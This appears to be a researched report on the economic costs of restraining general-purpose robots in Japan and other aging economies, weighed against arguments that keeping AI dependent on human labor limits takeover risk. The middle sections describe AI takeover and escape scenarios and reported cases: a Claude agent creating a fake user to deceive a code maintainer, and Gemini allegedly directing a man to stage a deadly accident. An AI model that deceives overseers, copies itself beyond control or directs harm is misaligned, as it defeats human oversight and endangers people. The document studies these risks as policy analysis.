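# Opportunity costs of restraining general-purpose robots in aging, labor-short economies

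## What does restraining robots mean, and why do aging economies want them?

A general-purpose robot is a mobile machine with arms or hands that its users can set to many different physical tasks, unlike a welding arm bolted to a factory floor, which does one job. Governments in aging countries hope that such robots will do work that employers can no longer find people to do. Japan's government wants about 10 million AI robots at work in the country by 2040, roughly one for every seven people now of working age.

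Some writers on AI risk want nearly the opposite. They think AI is safer under physical dependence, meaning that AI systems need human labor to build, power and maintain the hardware they run on, and millions of capable robots would reduce that dependence. The two aims conflict because a robot that can restock a supermarket shelf could, with different software, restock a parts bin in a robot factory.

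Restraint means laws or agreements that deliberately slow or limit the production or use of general-purpose robots. It could be a cap on the number sold, a license for each workplace, or a treaty between the countries that make the robots. Rules that slow robots without aiming to are not restraint, and many already exist. Japanese employers must fence off industrial robots with a rated output above 80 watts if the machines could endanger workers. A patrol robot that counts in traffic law as a small remotely operated vehicle needs a human operator, which reduces the labor it saves. The Inter-Ministry Conference on AI Robotics, in its *AI Robotics Implementation Roadmaps by Sector* (2026), lists both rules as obstacles for the government to review.

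### What a country gives up

The opportunity cost of restraining robots is the benefit a country forgoes by not using them, compared with the best alternative that remains. Most of the disagreement about the size of this cost is about what that alternative is.

A supermarket that cannot find anyone to refill its drinks shelves could raise the wage until somebody takes the job, or recruit abroad. It could also buy a single-purpose machine, such as a self-checkout till, and move a cashier to the shelves, or it could accept gaps on the shelves and close earlier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot would do the work for 3 million yen a year and a person would do it for 3.5 million. A ban on the robot would then cost the shop half a million yen a year, far less than the full value of stocked shelves.

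The country's loss can differ from the shop's. If the new shelf-stocker had no job before, the extra pay is mostly a transfer from the shop's owners and customers to the worker. If she leaves a care home to take the job, the shortage moves to the care home, and the country loses whatever care the home can no longer provide. So an alternative that works for one employer may fail when every employer tries it at once, which is the main worry in a country whose workforce is shrinking.

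A labor shortage is unfilled demand for workers at the pay and conditions now offered. Better pay or conditions may shrink it. Some published figures count current vacancies and others forecast a gap ten or fifteen years ahead, so the two shouldn't be added together.

### Fewer workers, more old people

Japan's working-age population outside Tokyo has fallen by about a fifth, or some 15 million people, in thirty years, according to the Cabinet Office's *The Current State of AI Policy* (2026). Other rich and middle-income economies are at earlier stages of the same process. The table gives rounded figures for 2024, based on counts by national statistical offices and, for the European Union, Eurostat. Its last column gives the old-age dependency ratio, the number of people aged 65 or over for every 100 aged 15 to 64.

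| Economy | People aged 15–64 (millions) | Share of population aged 65 or over | Old-age dependency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 74 | 29% | 49 |
| European Union | 287 | 22% | 34 |
| South Korea | 36 | 19% | 27 |
| China | about 965 | 16% | 23 |

South Korea looks young here only because its births collapsed recently. Its statistical office projects a ratio above 100 by 2072. But the ratio is a crude measure because it is based on age rather than employment, and many Japanese people keep working well past 65.

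Employers who compete for scarce workers normally bid up pay, but the Cabinet Office also reports that real wages per head in Japan rose only about 3% over the same thirty years, compared with about 50% in the United States. Either the scarcity is fairly new, or something else has held wages down, in which case robots are not the only remedy.

The inter-ministry conference's roadmaps also give reasons to want robots even where an employer could, at some price, still find a person. Forestry workers have accidents at about ten times the average rate for all Japanese industries. Skilled tradespeople on building sites lose hours to carrying materials, recording inspections and clearing up. The armed forces expect fewer recruits.

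Japan also has an industrial motive for wanting these robots. Its firms hold about 70% of the world market for industrial robots in fields such as cars and semiconductors. But they had only 11.7% of the market for service robots, which work in shops, warehouses and hospitals, in 2022, according to the economy ministry's *Secretariat Materials for the First AI Robotics Strategy Meeting* (2026). The government now wants more than 30% of the market for multi-purpose robots by 2040. How much restraint would affect this goal depends on which other countries take part. If Japan alone held back, American and Chinese firms would take the sales. If an agreement bound all three countries, Japan would lose much less ground to its rivals, though its own shops and building sites would still go without the robots.

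### Japan's 10 million robots

The target of 10 million appears in the inter-ministry conference's *AI Robotics Strategy* (2026), which the government adopted in March and amended in May. The Cabinet Secretariat chairs the conference and the economy ministry holds the vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Secretariat's minutes of the third meeting (2026). An earlier Cabinet Secretariat summary of the strategy set the same goal without a number, so the figure seems to date from the May amendment.

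The 10 million robots in Japan's strategy are what the ministries call multi-purpose robots: two-legged, four-legged and cart-type machines that move about, and autonomous robots that combine moving with handling objects. The strategy excludes self-driving cars and drones. Press reports differ on what the 10 million are, and *Japan plans to deploy 10 million robots by 2040*, in Tom's Guide, wrongly described them all as humanoids. The confusion may have started with the economy ministry, whose January slides described the category as centered on humanoids and put the four-legged and wheeled kinds in a footnote.

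This matters for the cost of restraint because a law on general-purpose robots would not cover a cart that patrols a car park and has no arms. Some of the 10 million, perhaps a large part, would remain if such a law passed.

The strategy names 18 fields:

- **Industry and building:** small-batch manufacturing, shipbuilding, civil engineering, building and infrastructure maintenance.
- **Services:** logistics, retail, hotels, restaurants and food manufacturing, medicine, care and security.
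- **Land and waste:** farming, forestry and waste disposal.
- **Public duties:** disaster response, policing and defense.

In their May roadmaps the ministries gave numbers for only some of these.

| Field | Target for 2030 | Target for 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing (small batches) | 160,000 | 2,210,000 |
| Logistics | 80,000 | 1,600,000 |
| Retail | 70,000 | 1,530,000 |
| Care | none | 700,000 |
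| Civil engineering and building | 30,000 | 620,000 |
| Security | 7,000 | 190,000 |

The 2040 column adds up to 6.85 million, which leaves more than 3 million robots not assigned to any sector in that edition. The edition did not yet include roadmaps for restaurants, food manufacturing or medicine. At the end of June, the industry minister, Ryosei Akazawa, announced a revised strategy that added those sectors, as The Star reported in *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026).

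The 2030 column adds up to about 350,000, so on the government's schedule nearly all the robots arrive in the 2030s. A limit from now until 2030 would keep few robots out of Japanese workplaces in those years. But the ministries' plan relies on a loop in which robots at work produce data, the data improve the AI models, and better models make the next robots cheaper and more useful. The limit would stop this loop near its start, so its larger effect would come after 2030.

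Ten million is also more than twice the number of industrial robots in all the world's factories in 2024, which the International Federation of Robotics put at about 4.7 million. The ministries' targets assume that they can make full use of all the policy resources they need. The inter-ministry conference concedes that government robot plans from 2015 and 2019 led to trials but to less everyday use than planners had hoped. Too few firms could install robots in difficult workplaces, and demand stayed too small to justify mass production. An estimate of the cost of restraint should therefore use the number of robots Japan would probably have got without it, which may be well below 10 million.

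To avoid a repeat, the state now plans to work on supply and demand together. Under the Cabinet Secretariat's *Main Policy Package Based on the AI Robotics Strategy*, it will subsidize purchases, buy robots itself for disaster response, construction and defense, help manufacturers pay for production lines, and set up a safety certification system. Digital Today, in *Japan to invest 100 trillion won in physical AI through 2040*, put combined public and private investment in physical AI (AI that perceives and acts in the material world) at 10.5 trillion yen by 2040.

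The largest single grant pays for software. In June 2026 the industry ministry awarded 387.3 billion yen for this fiscal year to a project under Noetra, a company that SoftBank and other firms founded to develop AI models in Japan, as Jiji Press reported in *Japan to Provide Aid for Domestic AI Development Project* (2026). The total could reach about 1 trillion yen over five years, or $6.1 billion by Asia Times' conversion, though The Manila Times (2026) reported that the amount depends on results. Noetra, whose core members are Sony, SoftBank, NEC and Honda, announced in July that 44 companies and organizations had invested.

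Noetra's job is to build a foundation model, a large AI model that other developers adapt to their own uses. The model is meant to process text, images, video and sound, and later to represent physical space. AIST, a national research institute, does the project's more exploratory research. NEDO, the state agency that funds the work, says in its project outline that users in Japan will receive the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, before the project ends. A separate body, the AI Robot Association, is developing a model specifically for robots and plans to release a first open version around June 2027.

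### What the robots can do in late 2026

The ministries that want 10 million robots acknowledge the limits of current ones in their roadmaps, which classify robots by how they move and how they handle things. Wheeled robots are common in simple settings such as flat factory floors, but they still have trouble planning a route outdoors or through clutter. Legged robots have trouble planning routes and walking steadily even in simple settings. Typical failures include a robot losing track of where it is and stopping, or misjudging whether it can fit through a gap and repeatedly taking detours. Some robots fall over. Staff have to adjust the robots beforehand and step in occasionally, which uses up some of the labor the robots were meant to save.

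Robots are further behind at handling objects. Conventional robot arms, which repeat movements an engineer has programmed, are fast and precise at one simple job. Robots that use AI to choose their own movements do only simple work so far, and more slowly and less precisely. Most of their tasks require only gripping and letting go. When they use their fingers for more than this, the job usually allows a second try.

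That leaves a short list of jobs where development or introduction has begun and the ministries think practical use is a year or two away. These jobs are carrying parts between stations in factories, moving goods across warehouses, stacking cases on pallets, loading trucks, cleaning shop floors, refilling drinks shelves, patrolling buildings, and marking out lines and taking measurements on building sites. Some of them don't require hands. In care, the ministries expect robots to serve meals, tidy rooms and record data before about 2030, and to lift people, bathe them and help them use the toilet only after that.

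The roadmaps give targets but no count of robots now at work. A goal of 160,000 for all small-batch manufacturing by 2030 suggests that few are in use today. The wire report that The Star published in July also described the use and performance of AI robots in real settings as limited.

Safety in shared spaces is a separate problem. *Quality Management of Physical AI* (2026), from a working group at AIST, looked at robots that work beside people in homes, kitchens and care, and found no settled list of hazards. Existing lists can omit even the sharp edges of a broken plate. Tests mostly check one task at a time, and a robot can pass while doing something dangerous along the way.

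Part of the trouble is that robots have too few examples to learn from. The AI Robot Association, in *The Potential of Embodied AI in Livestock Farming* (2026), said robot data is in overwhelmingly short supply. The association collects more by having people steer robots remotely and recording the movements.

So the loss from restraint today would be small. The estimated loss in 2040 depends on a forecast that robots will master tasks that need dexterous fingers, which the ministries place after 2030. Given how fast other kinds of AI have improved, that forecast could as easily be too cautious as too bold.

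### Slowing robots and slowing AI software

Most AI, including chatbots, coding agents and systems that do office work, could keep improving even if a law limited the number of general-purpose robots. But restricting AI software in general would also slow robots, because their progress now depends largely on models that turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into movements.

Estimates of what robots are worth often include gains from AI software. Japan's Cabinet Office cites a calculation that robots, self-driving vehicles and AI together could cut the country's working hours by 17.2% on average, equal to the work of about 12 million full-time people. Restraining robots would forfeit only part of that, because an office that saves hours with a language model would go on saving them. Some of the savings in the robot roadmaps would also remain, such as those from automatic record-keeping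 in care homes, which needs cameras and software much more than robot arms.

The boundary is harder to draw inside the robot. The ministries want Japanese makers to move to "software-defined" robots, whose functions come from programs that the maker can update after sale. A two-armed robot might be permitted only to stack boxes when it is sold, then gain the ability to assemble motors through a download two years later. A limit that counted robots by their use at the time of sale would not account for this change. Lawmakers would have to regulate what the robot's hardware can do or control its updates, and controlling updates would bring them back to regulating software.

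## What safety would come from keeping AI dependent on human labor?

AI systems can't yet maintain the machines they run on. People replace failed chips in data centers, repair power lines and work in the factories that make new chips. An AI system that killed those people, or stopped them working, would soon lose its electricity and later its supply of hardware. If it had goals that took years to reach, it would have a reason to leave people alive. General-purpose robots could remove that reason by doing the repairs and building more robots. Delaying these robots would preserve the reason for longer, and researchers could spend the extra years making AI safe.

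Some weaknesses in this argument don't depend on any forecast. A system that malfunctions, or that a terrorist directs, may have no need to keep running, so its dependence on human labor might not restrain it. Researchers would also spend the extra years trying to make a steadily stronger system safe, which they would not have to do during a pause in AI development.

### What AI would need in order to survive without people

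In a January 2026 essay, Ajeya Cotra of the AI research organization METR described the point at which AI would no longer physically depend on humans. She calls AI systems and their machines self-sufficient if they would keep copying themselves indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. At first they might fit more copies onto their existing chips. After that they would have to use robots to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the chips, and put up buildings and power stations. Over longer periods they would have to find new materials as old ones ran short and protect themselves against geomagnetic storms.

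Intelligence alone wouldn't meet this definition. Suppose an AI system knew how to run every power plant in the world, but people still ran them and few robots existed. If the people died, the system might fail to get enough robots working before the grid went down, although Cotra adds that it might find some creative way around this. Restraining robots would be meant to keep AI in this position, where it knows how to maintain itself but lacks the robots to do it.

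Cotra doubts that this dependence would last. Once AI can do the work, she thinks regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks would delay its spread through the AI industry by no more than a couple of years. AI companies already automate their own research as fast as they can, and they could move into any part of the supply chain that lagged. But part of her reasoning is that the industry faces little regulation, and a restraint law would change that. The safety value of restraint depends heavily on whether such a law could extend the delay from two years to, say, ten. Cotra calls the length of the delay an open research problem.

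Her forecast is that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and more likely than not will exist within ten, by early 2036.

### Ten years or fifty

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, was far more skeptical in Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate in Asterisk magazine. He put the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years below 10%, and his median estimate was 50 years. He also saw a 10% or 20% chance that it would never happen.

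Much of their dispute was about whether today's robots are limited more by their hardware or their intelligence. Lee pointed to the human hand, which is full of touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object without crushing it. Cotra thinks limited intelligence holds robots back more, as it did with self-driving cars. If she is right, better AI would make existing robot designs useful, and manufacturers already produce humanoids by the thousand. She accepted that roboticists disagree about hands, and wanted to know whether anyone could build a great robotic hand for $100 million.

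Lee considered upkeep just as important. A person can work for decades, but a prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repair within days. He saw Starship's sidewalk delivery robots working well six years earlier and expected them to be everywhere soon, but that hasn't happened. Cotra asked whether he would extrapolate from a clear trend of robot production doubling every year. He agreed that costs fall predictably as production grows, but thought reliability was much harder to forecast. Waymo's cars handled 99% of cases correctly a decade ago, and nobody could predict how long it would take to fix the remaining errors.

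AI may also depend on workers' tacit knowledge, which isn't written in manuals. Lee said that if everyone in the chip industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replied that companies will train AI on this knowledge because chip factories can't keep up with demand, which makes automating them profitable. Future systems may also be able to learn unfamiliar tasks by reading and experimenting. Lee agreed that people would push to automate the jobs that limit chip production.

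If Lee is right overall, AI will depend on human labor for decades even without a law to keep it dependent, so restraining robots would add very little safety before the middle of the century. General-purpose robots might become good enough to fill drinks shelves and carry meals in care homes long before they could keep a chip factory running. In that period, a country that restrained them would lose their help in shops and care homes, even though AI would still depend on people to make its chips.

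Estimating how many people AI needs might be more useful than estimating a date. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions. She argues that the danger changes if automation cuts that to a few thousand, because an AI system might recruit or coerce that many people. Lee thinks a few thousand is far too low. Some of the jobs are in a mine in Chile and others involve connecting cables in crawl spaces, so the necessary people can't all live in one place.

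Japan's planned 10 million robots would be a large number on this scale. If they were as able as people and worked around the clock, they could do the work of about 30 million people. This is an upper limit, because they won't all have arms and the ones that do may be clumsy. Still, that much potential labor is a reason someone worried about an AI takeover might care how many robots Japan puts in workplaces such as shops.

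### How fast robots could multiply

The time gained through restraint also depends on how quickly robots could multiply once they could build one another. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar published by the research group Forethought, estimates that speed.

They expect industry to grow in three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, watching them through phones or other sensors and advising each one in real time. More productive workers might double output, better-run firms might triple it, and office workers who moved to manual jobs might double it again, for a total gain of roughly ten times. Once people can't work any more efficiently, robots and other machines replace them and start to build their own successors. In the last stage, the machines become microscopic, because small things are quicker to build.

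The estimate that robot numbers might double in about a year applies to the start of the middle stage. It assumes today's physical technology and abundant AI that can control a robot as well as people control their own bodies. Forethought derived this estimate in two ways.

One way to estimate how fast the stock of factories and machines could double is to compare its value with the value it adds each year. American manufacturers used $5.4 trillion of physical capital in 2022 and added $2.6 trillion of value (Forethought misprints both figures as billions). If all that output consisted of new factories and machines, the stock would double in about two years (5.4 ÷ 2.6). Better direction by AI might cut the time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less. This calculation leaves out the cost of human labor, but Forethought thinks running factories day and night would more than make up for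 it.

The other way is to work out how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three shifts at twice the average pace would do $240,000 worth of work a year, and it costs about $100,000 to make, so it would pay for itself in five months. But making robots on this scale would require new factories, and building them in a few weeks would be extremely expensive, if it is possible at all. Forethought therefore raises the estimate to between one and two years, then halves it because AI would replace the human planning and design work now included in a robot's price.

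Neither method gives more than a rough order of magnitude. Forethought's main text gives a doubling time of about one year, but its appendix concludes with "a few years", and the last doubling of the world's robots took six. Still, Forethought and Lee are closer on manufacturing alone than their views of the future suggest. Manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 humanoids by May 2025. Going from 100,000 to 100 million takes about ten doublings, or ten years if each takes one year and 20 if each takes two. Lee guessed that going from a working prototype to 100 million or more takes 10 to 20 years.

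Forethought expects the pace to increase, though, because manufacturers get better at building things as they build more of them. It thinks the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubled. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings in the number of robots, the same ten doublings would take less than five and a half years.

This arithmetic also gives a rough estimate of what restraint could achieve. If a worldwide limit held the number of robots at 100,000 when it would otherwise have reached 10 million, any later build-up would need between six and seven extra doublings. At one doubling a year, AI would depend on people for six or seven years longer. That would be a substantial gain if the later build-up had to start from those 100,000 robots.

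### Taking control while people still do the work

Cotra grants that AI systems could plausibly take over the world, and keep firm control of it, while people still did key physical tasks. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, cites her in a research note on robotics for the view that any durable takeover requires self-sufficiency, but she claims only that AI must be self-sufficient before it kills everyone. According to The Sociable, a 2025 RAND study likewise listed survival without human maintainers among four things AI would need to cause extinction.

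Even if AI still depended on human labor, it could run the world by giving people instructions through earpieces. Lee thinks this would become possible a decade or more before robots could do everything people do, though he believes it would take tens of millions of workers and hopes they wouldn't put up with it. In the first stage of the industrial explosion Forethought describes, AI directs human workers in much the same way to raise productivity. Workers might therefore be used to taking orders from AI long before any system tried to use those orders for its own ends.

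However, human workers notice things and can refuse to help. In the comments under an article in his newsletter, Understanding AI, Lee argued that a rogue AI couldn't quietly hire a workforce to build weapons. He said local officials would want to meet the chief executive before permitting a large factory, and employees would realize what they were making and report it. *The Case for Physical AI Safety* (2026), a white paper from the new Physical AI Safety Institute (PAISI), describes a lawsuit that gives this view some support. According to the allegations, Google's Gemini sent a man to a storage unit at Miami International Airport to stage an accident that would destroy a truck and eliminate the witnesses. When the truck didn't come, the man gave up and went home.

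But people can refuse only if they understand what is happening. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that during a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute earlier in 2026, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to GitHub, a site where programmers share software. The agent then created a fake user to persuade the human maintainer that its request was reasonable. An AI system that can deceive one maintainer could perhaps deceive a few thousand people, but it would have a harder time deceiving tens of millions.

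The need for human cooperation also restrains people who might misuse AI. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a robot-safety laboratory called Convergent Robotics, point out that a coup needs soldiers to cooperate. Robot forces could reduce the number of people who must agree from thousands to a few leaders. This is a good reason to limit military robots, but a much weaker reason to limit robots that serve meals.

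Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* argues that an AI system that had taken control would be in no hurry, because it would probably stay in control for as long as it liked. It could have people build the robots it lacked, and no law restraining robots would stop it, since the governments that enforced the law would already have lost. The AI's dependence on human labor might keep people alive for some years, which is worth something, but limits on robots can prevent a takeover only if they work before the AI gains control.

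### Ways around a limit on robots

AI might also become independent of human labor without general-purpose robots. Cotra can imagine highly intelligent systems directing laboratory research that produces tiny, partly biological machines that can copy themselves. Forethought cites fruit flies, whose numbers can double within days, as evidence that something small with a brain can multiply that fast. Lee accepts that sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find a way, but thinks it could take decades.

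Nobody can put a firm probability on this route, but Cotra thinks a very low one would be hard to justify. The early experiments would still need people to carry them out, and those people would have some chance to notice what was happening and stop. Rules for biology laboratories might help them a good deal, but a law about robots with arms would not help them at all.

Single-purpose machines are a more ordinary way around the law. Lee expects them to do 95% to 99% of many jobs, with a person left to carry parts or fix breakdowns. Cotra thinks general-purpose robots will probably have to do the remaining work in mining, construction and repair. If both are right, restraint would at least apply to the last stage of automation, which would end AI's need for people. But the number of people needed could fall a lot before then, even if every country obeyed the law.

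The strongest objection to relying on the six or seven years of extra dependence is that delayed robots could arrive in a rush. In an interview that Rodriguez summarized, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 forecast, imagined governments and firms converting all the world's car factories to make robots, as countries converted factories in wartime. In his scenario, superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, would control the robots from data centers. Unskilled workers might do the building at first, with AI coaching them through their phones.

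Such conversions have already begun on a small scale. Tesla replaced car assembly lines in Fremont, California, with lines for its Optimus humanoid (Shah, 2026, *They're coming for our bodies*). Elon Musk hopes to make a million of the robots a year, though Shah expects humanoids to fail. If ten car plants each reached that target, they would make 10 million robots a year. The extra dependence would then last only as long as it took to convert the plants and find enough motors and other parts.

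A rush to deploy robots could be more dangerous than a gradual build-up, because the robots would arrive when AI was much stronger and people would have had less practice finding faults in robots run by weaker AI.

Defenders of restraint can partly reply that limiting robots at work would prolong the shortage of robot training data. Coefficient Giving thinks this shortage holds robots back more than a lack of computing power does. It cites a finding by the research group Epoch AI that the largest models for handling objects use only about 1% of the computing power of frontier AI models in other fields. But it warns that better simulation could ease the shortage quickly. Stronger AI would presumably help build the simulations, so the shortage may limit robots least when that limit is most needed.

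### Christiano's three years

A warning Paul Christiano gave in Toronto in November 2026 makes the timing look worse still. Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, helped invent the method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He told his audience that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as putting the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

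Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems with their own goals make the decisions that matter on Earth, and that neither an ordinary citizen nor the American president could stop them. This definition doesn't require AI to be self-sufficient. He thinks many people might well die during the transition or soon after.

Christiano's most immediate fear doesn't involve robots either. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarizes a scenario in which a swarm of AI agents takes control of the company that made it and copies itself onto outside computers. Billions of copies then seize the infrastructure that runs on the internet and overthrow the US government. Christiano also said that AI could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against one another, according to *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026). The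 public might not be able to tell whether AI, a company or the government was causing the trouble.

In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano put the risk of AI takeover over the next year nearer 10% than 1%, and the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down. The three years that worry him most end in late 2029, before most of Japan's planned robots are due, so a Japanese limit on robots would change little in that period. AI would still need millions of people during those years, so any protection this dependence offers would exist without a new law.

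Restraint would matter more if the world got through those years without a takeover, which other forecasters think fairly likely. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the economist Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, the year by which Japan wants its 10 million robots. On his timeline, Japan would be installing robots in the 2030s as AI came close to being able to do without people, so a limit in that decade might gain useful time.

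Christiano's own remedy is for the leading laboratories to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. "I think they should stop that right now," he said (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). If he is right about the risk, such a pause would address the cause directly and leave Japan free to install robots that run on existing models.

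### Who proposes restraint

Outright proposals to hold robots back are rare, and the clearest ones come from outside the main AI-safety organizations. Butler (2025), in *Embodied AI is the red line we cannot cross*, called for an international treaty forbidding anyone to give AI a robot body. It would also keep AI out of cars, aircraft, ships and the power grid, so it would cost far more than a limit on general-purpose robots alone.

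A commenter on Lee's newsletter suggested a narrower ban, on robots with human-level dexterity, "so the computers still need us to maintain them". Another reader proposed allowing repair robots controlled by an on-site operator. The commenter objected that inspectors can detect a dexterous robot more easily than a hidden wireless connection, but conceded that a ban would have a huge economic cost. Lee would rather keep AI from controlling weapons and key infrastructure.

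Most of the people who draw attention to AI's dependence on human labor propose something other than preserving it. Cotra uses AI self-sufficiency as a milestone for forecasts, and she warns against waiting for it before taking safety measures. The Physical AI Safety Institute wants more research on how to understand and control the models that run robots. It counts more than $18.7 billion raised by companies that build such models, and almost no dedicated funding for making them safe. Convergent Robotics plans to attack robot models to find their weaknesses. The campaign declaration in *Say No To Reckless AI*, by Stop the Race to Replace Humans, would prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, and would ban AI that can copy itself, but it sets no limit on robots. RAND found no straightforward way to regulate risky combinations of robotics and AI without hindering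 innovation.

Coefficient Giving comes closest to treating restraint as a research question. It is offering to fund research on whether people can strengthen AI's reliance on them, and whether regulation or supply-chain friction could create a meaningful gap between what robots can do and what they are used for.

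## How many care workers will be missing, and how much of the gap could robots fill?

Japan will need about 2.72 million care workers in 2040, roughly 570,000 more than the 2.15 million it had in 2022, according to the health ministry, which repeated the 570,000 figure in June 2026 slides on care technology. If the government meets its target of 700,000 care robots by 2040, there would be more than one robot for each additional worker needed.

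Most evidence on technology in Japanese care homes concerns bed sensors, record-keeping software and lifting aids. None of these is a general-purpose robot, so a restraint law wouldn't restrict them. The care sector's loss from such a law would be only the part of the worker gap that a robot with arms could fill and these tools can't.

### How forecasters arrive at a shortfall

Forecasters multiply the number of old people in each age group by the share likely to use care, add up the users, and multiply the total by the number of staff per user. This gives the number of workers needed. They then subtract the number of workers they expect to be available to get the shortfall.

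A shortfall of care workers is a fairly small difference between two large numbers, the workers needed and the workers available, so a modest error in either can double it or eliminate it. For example, a hypothetical town has 1,000 people over 85. If half of them use care and each worker looks after five users, the town needs 100 workers. If it is expected to have 80, it will be 20 short. If people stay healthier and only 45% use care, the town needs 90 workers and the shortfall halves, although the need has fallen by only a tenth.

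Japan's figure is based on the plans municipalities draw up for public long-term care insurance, in which they estimate how much home help, day care and residential care people will use. Prefectures convert these estimates into the number of staff needed, and the ministry adds up the results. It then subtracts the 2022 workforce from the 2040 need, so the 570,000 is the number of workers Japan must add, about 32,000 a year. It isn't a forecast of unfilled posts, because the ministry doesn't forecast the supply of workers. If more people leave care work than join it, the shortfall in 2040 will be larger than 570,000.

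The machine-translated English version of the Digital Agency's *Field Productivity Dashboard* mistakenly gives the 2022 base as 2.4 million, which is the health ministry's estimate of the need in 2026. Using that base would shrink the gap to 320,000. The figures also count each part-time worker as a whole person, so 570,000 care workers are fewer than 570,000 worker-equivalents (the work of one full-time person each).

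The gap measured by current vacancies is smaller. The *2025 Survey on Staffing in Special Nursing Homes* (Welfare and Medical Service Agency, 2026) found that 64.0% of special nursing homes, the main long-stay homes for people who need constant help, were short of staff in late 2025. Those homes were short by 5.5 people on average. Japan has about 11,000 special nursing homes, so if the sample is typical, they are short of about 40,000 staff in total. The sample may not be typical, because the agency surveyed its own borrowers and a standing panel. The share of homes that were short had fallen by five percentage points in a year, while the average shortage had grown by 1.9 people.

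### Forecasts for other aging economies

South Korea's projected shortage of care workers is larger than Japan's relative to its working-age population. The Korea Development Institute, a government think tank, expects demand for long-term care in 2043 to be more than 2.4 times its 2023 level, Asia Business Daily reported. It expects the number of caregivers to peak at 806,000 in 2034 and then fall, because the work relies heavily on women in their 50s and 60s who will soon be old themselves. Keeping today's level of service would take another 990,000 workers, about 2.7% of the country's present working-age population, compared with 0.8% for Japan's gap.

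A South Korean presidential committee also projects a shortage of nearly a million care workers in 20 years, according to KPL's *Republic of Korea expected to face shortage of 1 mln care workers* (2025). The committee expects the number of people aged 85 and over to more than triple by 2045. The shortage expected in 2028 is much smaller, with 800,000 workers needed and 690,000 available, according to a forecast cited in The Star's *South Korea may need foreign workers to fill 110,000 elderly care jobs* (2026).

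The Bank of Korea forecasts a shortage of 610,000 to 1.55 million care workers in 2042, according to Asia Business Daily. Newspapers tend to quote the upper figure, but the bank also counts babysitters and housekeepers as part of the care market, as The Korea Times (2024) reported. A robot that helps in nursing homes would do little to reduce that part of the shortage.

The size of Germany's shortage depends heavily on how many people choose care work. In 2024 the Federal Statistical Office projected that the country would need 2.15 million nurses and care workers in 2049, including those in hospitals. Germany will be 280,000 short if the share of people who choose this work keeps growing as it has recently, and 690,000 short if that share stays the same. Press reports often give a shortage of several million for China, but most of these figures come from dividing the number of disabled old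 people by a desirable staffing ratio. The result is the number of carers China would have if it met that standard, not the number of jobs employers are trying to fill.

### What machines do for each task

Care work involves many tasks, and machines are much further along with some than with others. In autumn 2025 the health ministry asked 19,606 care providers which technologies they had, and 6,875 replied. The table combines their answers with time savings from the ministry's trials. The percentages are for residential services, which include short stays and group homes.

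| Task | What the machines do | Services that have them | Time saved in trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Software stores, summarizes and passes on notes | 56.4% | 6 minutes per worker per shift |
| Night checks | Sensors alert staff when a resident gets up or falls | 47.2% | 17 minutes per night worker |
| Bathing | Lifts and special baths support the resident while staff wash | 26.2% | no figure |
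| Lifting | Hoists and wearable supports take some of the weight | 15.8% | 9 minutes per toilet visit, when one worker can replace two |
| Company | Talking robots and robot pets | 2.9% | no figure |
| Toileting | Sensors predict or detect when a resident needs help | 2.2% | 3 minutes per worker per shift |

Three years earlier, only 10.2% of residential services had records software, and 30.0% had monitoring equipment. The tools that spread fastest involve no physical contact with residents, even though lifting and toileting wear out workers' backs.

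Actu Alt Plus' *Japon : maisons de retraite, le capteur plutôt que le robot* (2026) gives different figures, with 66.7% of residential homes using bed sensors every day and 9.1% using transfer aids, the machines that help move someone between a bed and a wheelchair. The figures come from the Care Work Foundation's October 2025 survey of 8,955 establishments, which measured daily use and grouped the homes differently. The ministry also excluded from its percentages the extra homes it had sampled because they received technology bonuses, which would lower its numbers. In both surveys, sensors are far more common than lifting aids, even though the state offers up to 1 million yen for a lifting or bathing device and only 300,000 yen for most others.

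Single-purpose machines can succeed at physical work. A bathing aid costs 3.3 million yen on average, and 97% of the services that bought one still use it. By contrast, 18.7% of those that bought lifting aids have stopped using them. Of all the buyers, 84% said the aids reduced strain on staff, but only 39% said they made the work more efficient. Bathing aids matter more when judging what would be lost by restraining general-purpose robots, because they would remain legal and a general-purpose robot would have to outperform them.

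General-purpose robots are barely used in care work yet. At a Tokyo trade fair in October 2026, a robot called Ena folded a T-shirt, put it in a tote bag and closed the zip, the Korean newspaper Financial News reported. A person was controlling it remotely. Its maker, Enactic, is still developing it and wants it to do jobs that don't need a trained care worker, such as cleaning and sorting laundry.

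Many homes already give those jobs to care assistants, paid staff who need less training than care workers. In the ministry's survey, 39% of providers employed assistants, mostly to clean, change linen and prepare meals, and 78.5% of those providers agreed that assistants reduced the physical load on care workers. If a home can find an assistant, the opportunity cost of banning a laundry robot is therefore closer to the assistant's wage than to that of a qualified care worker.

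### When robots add work

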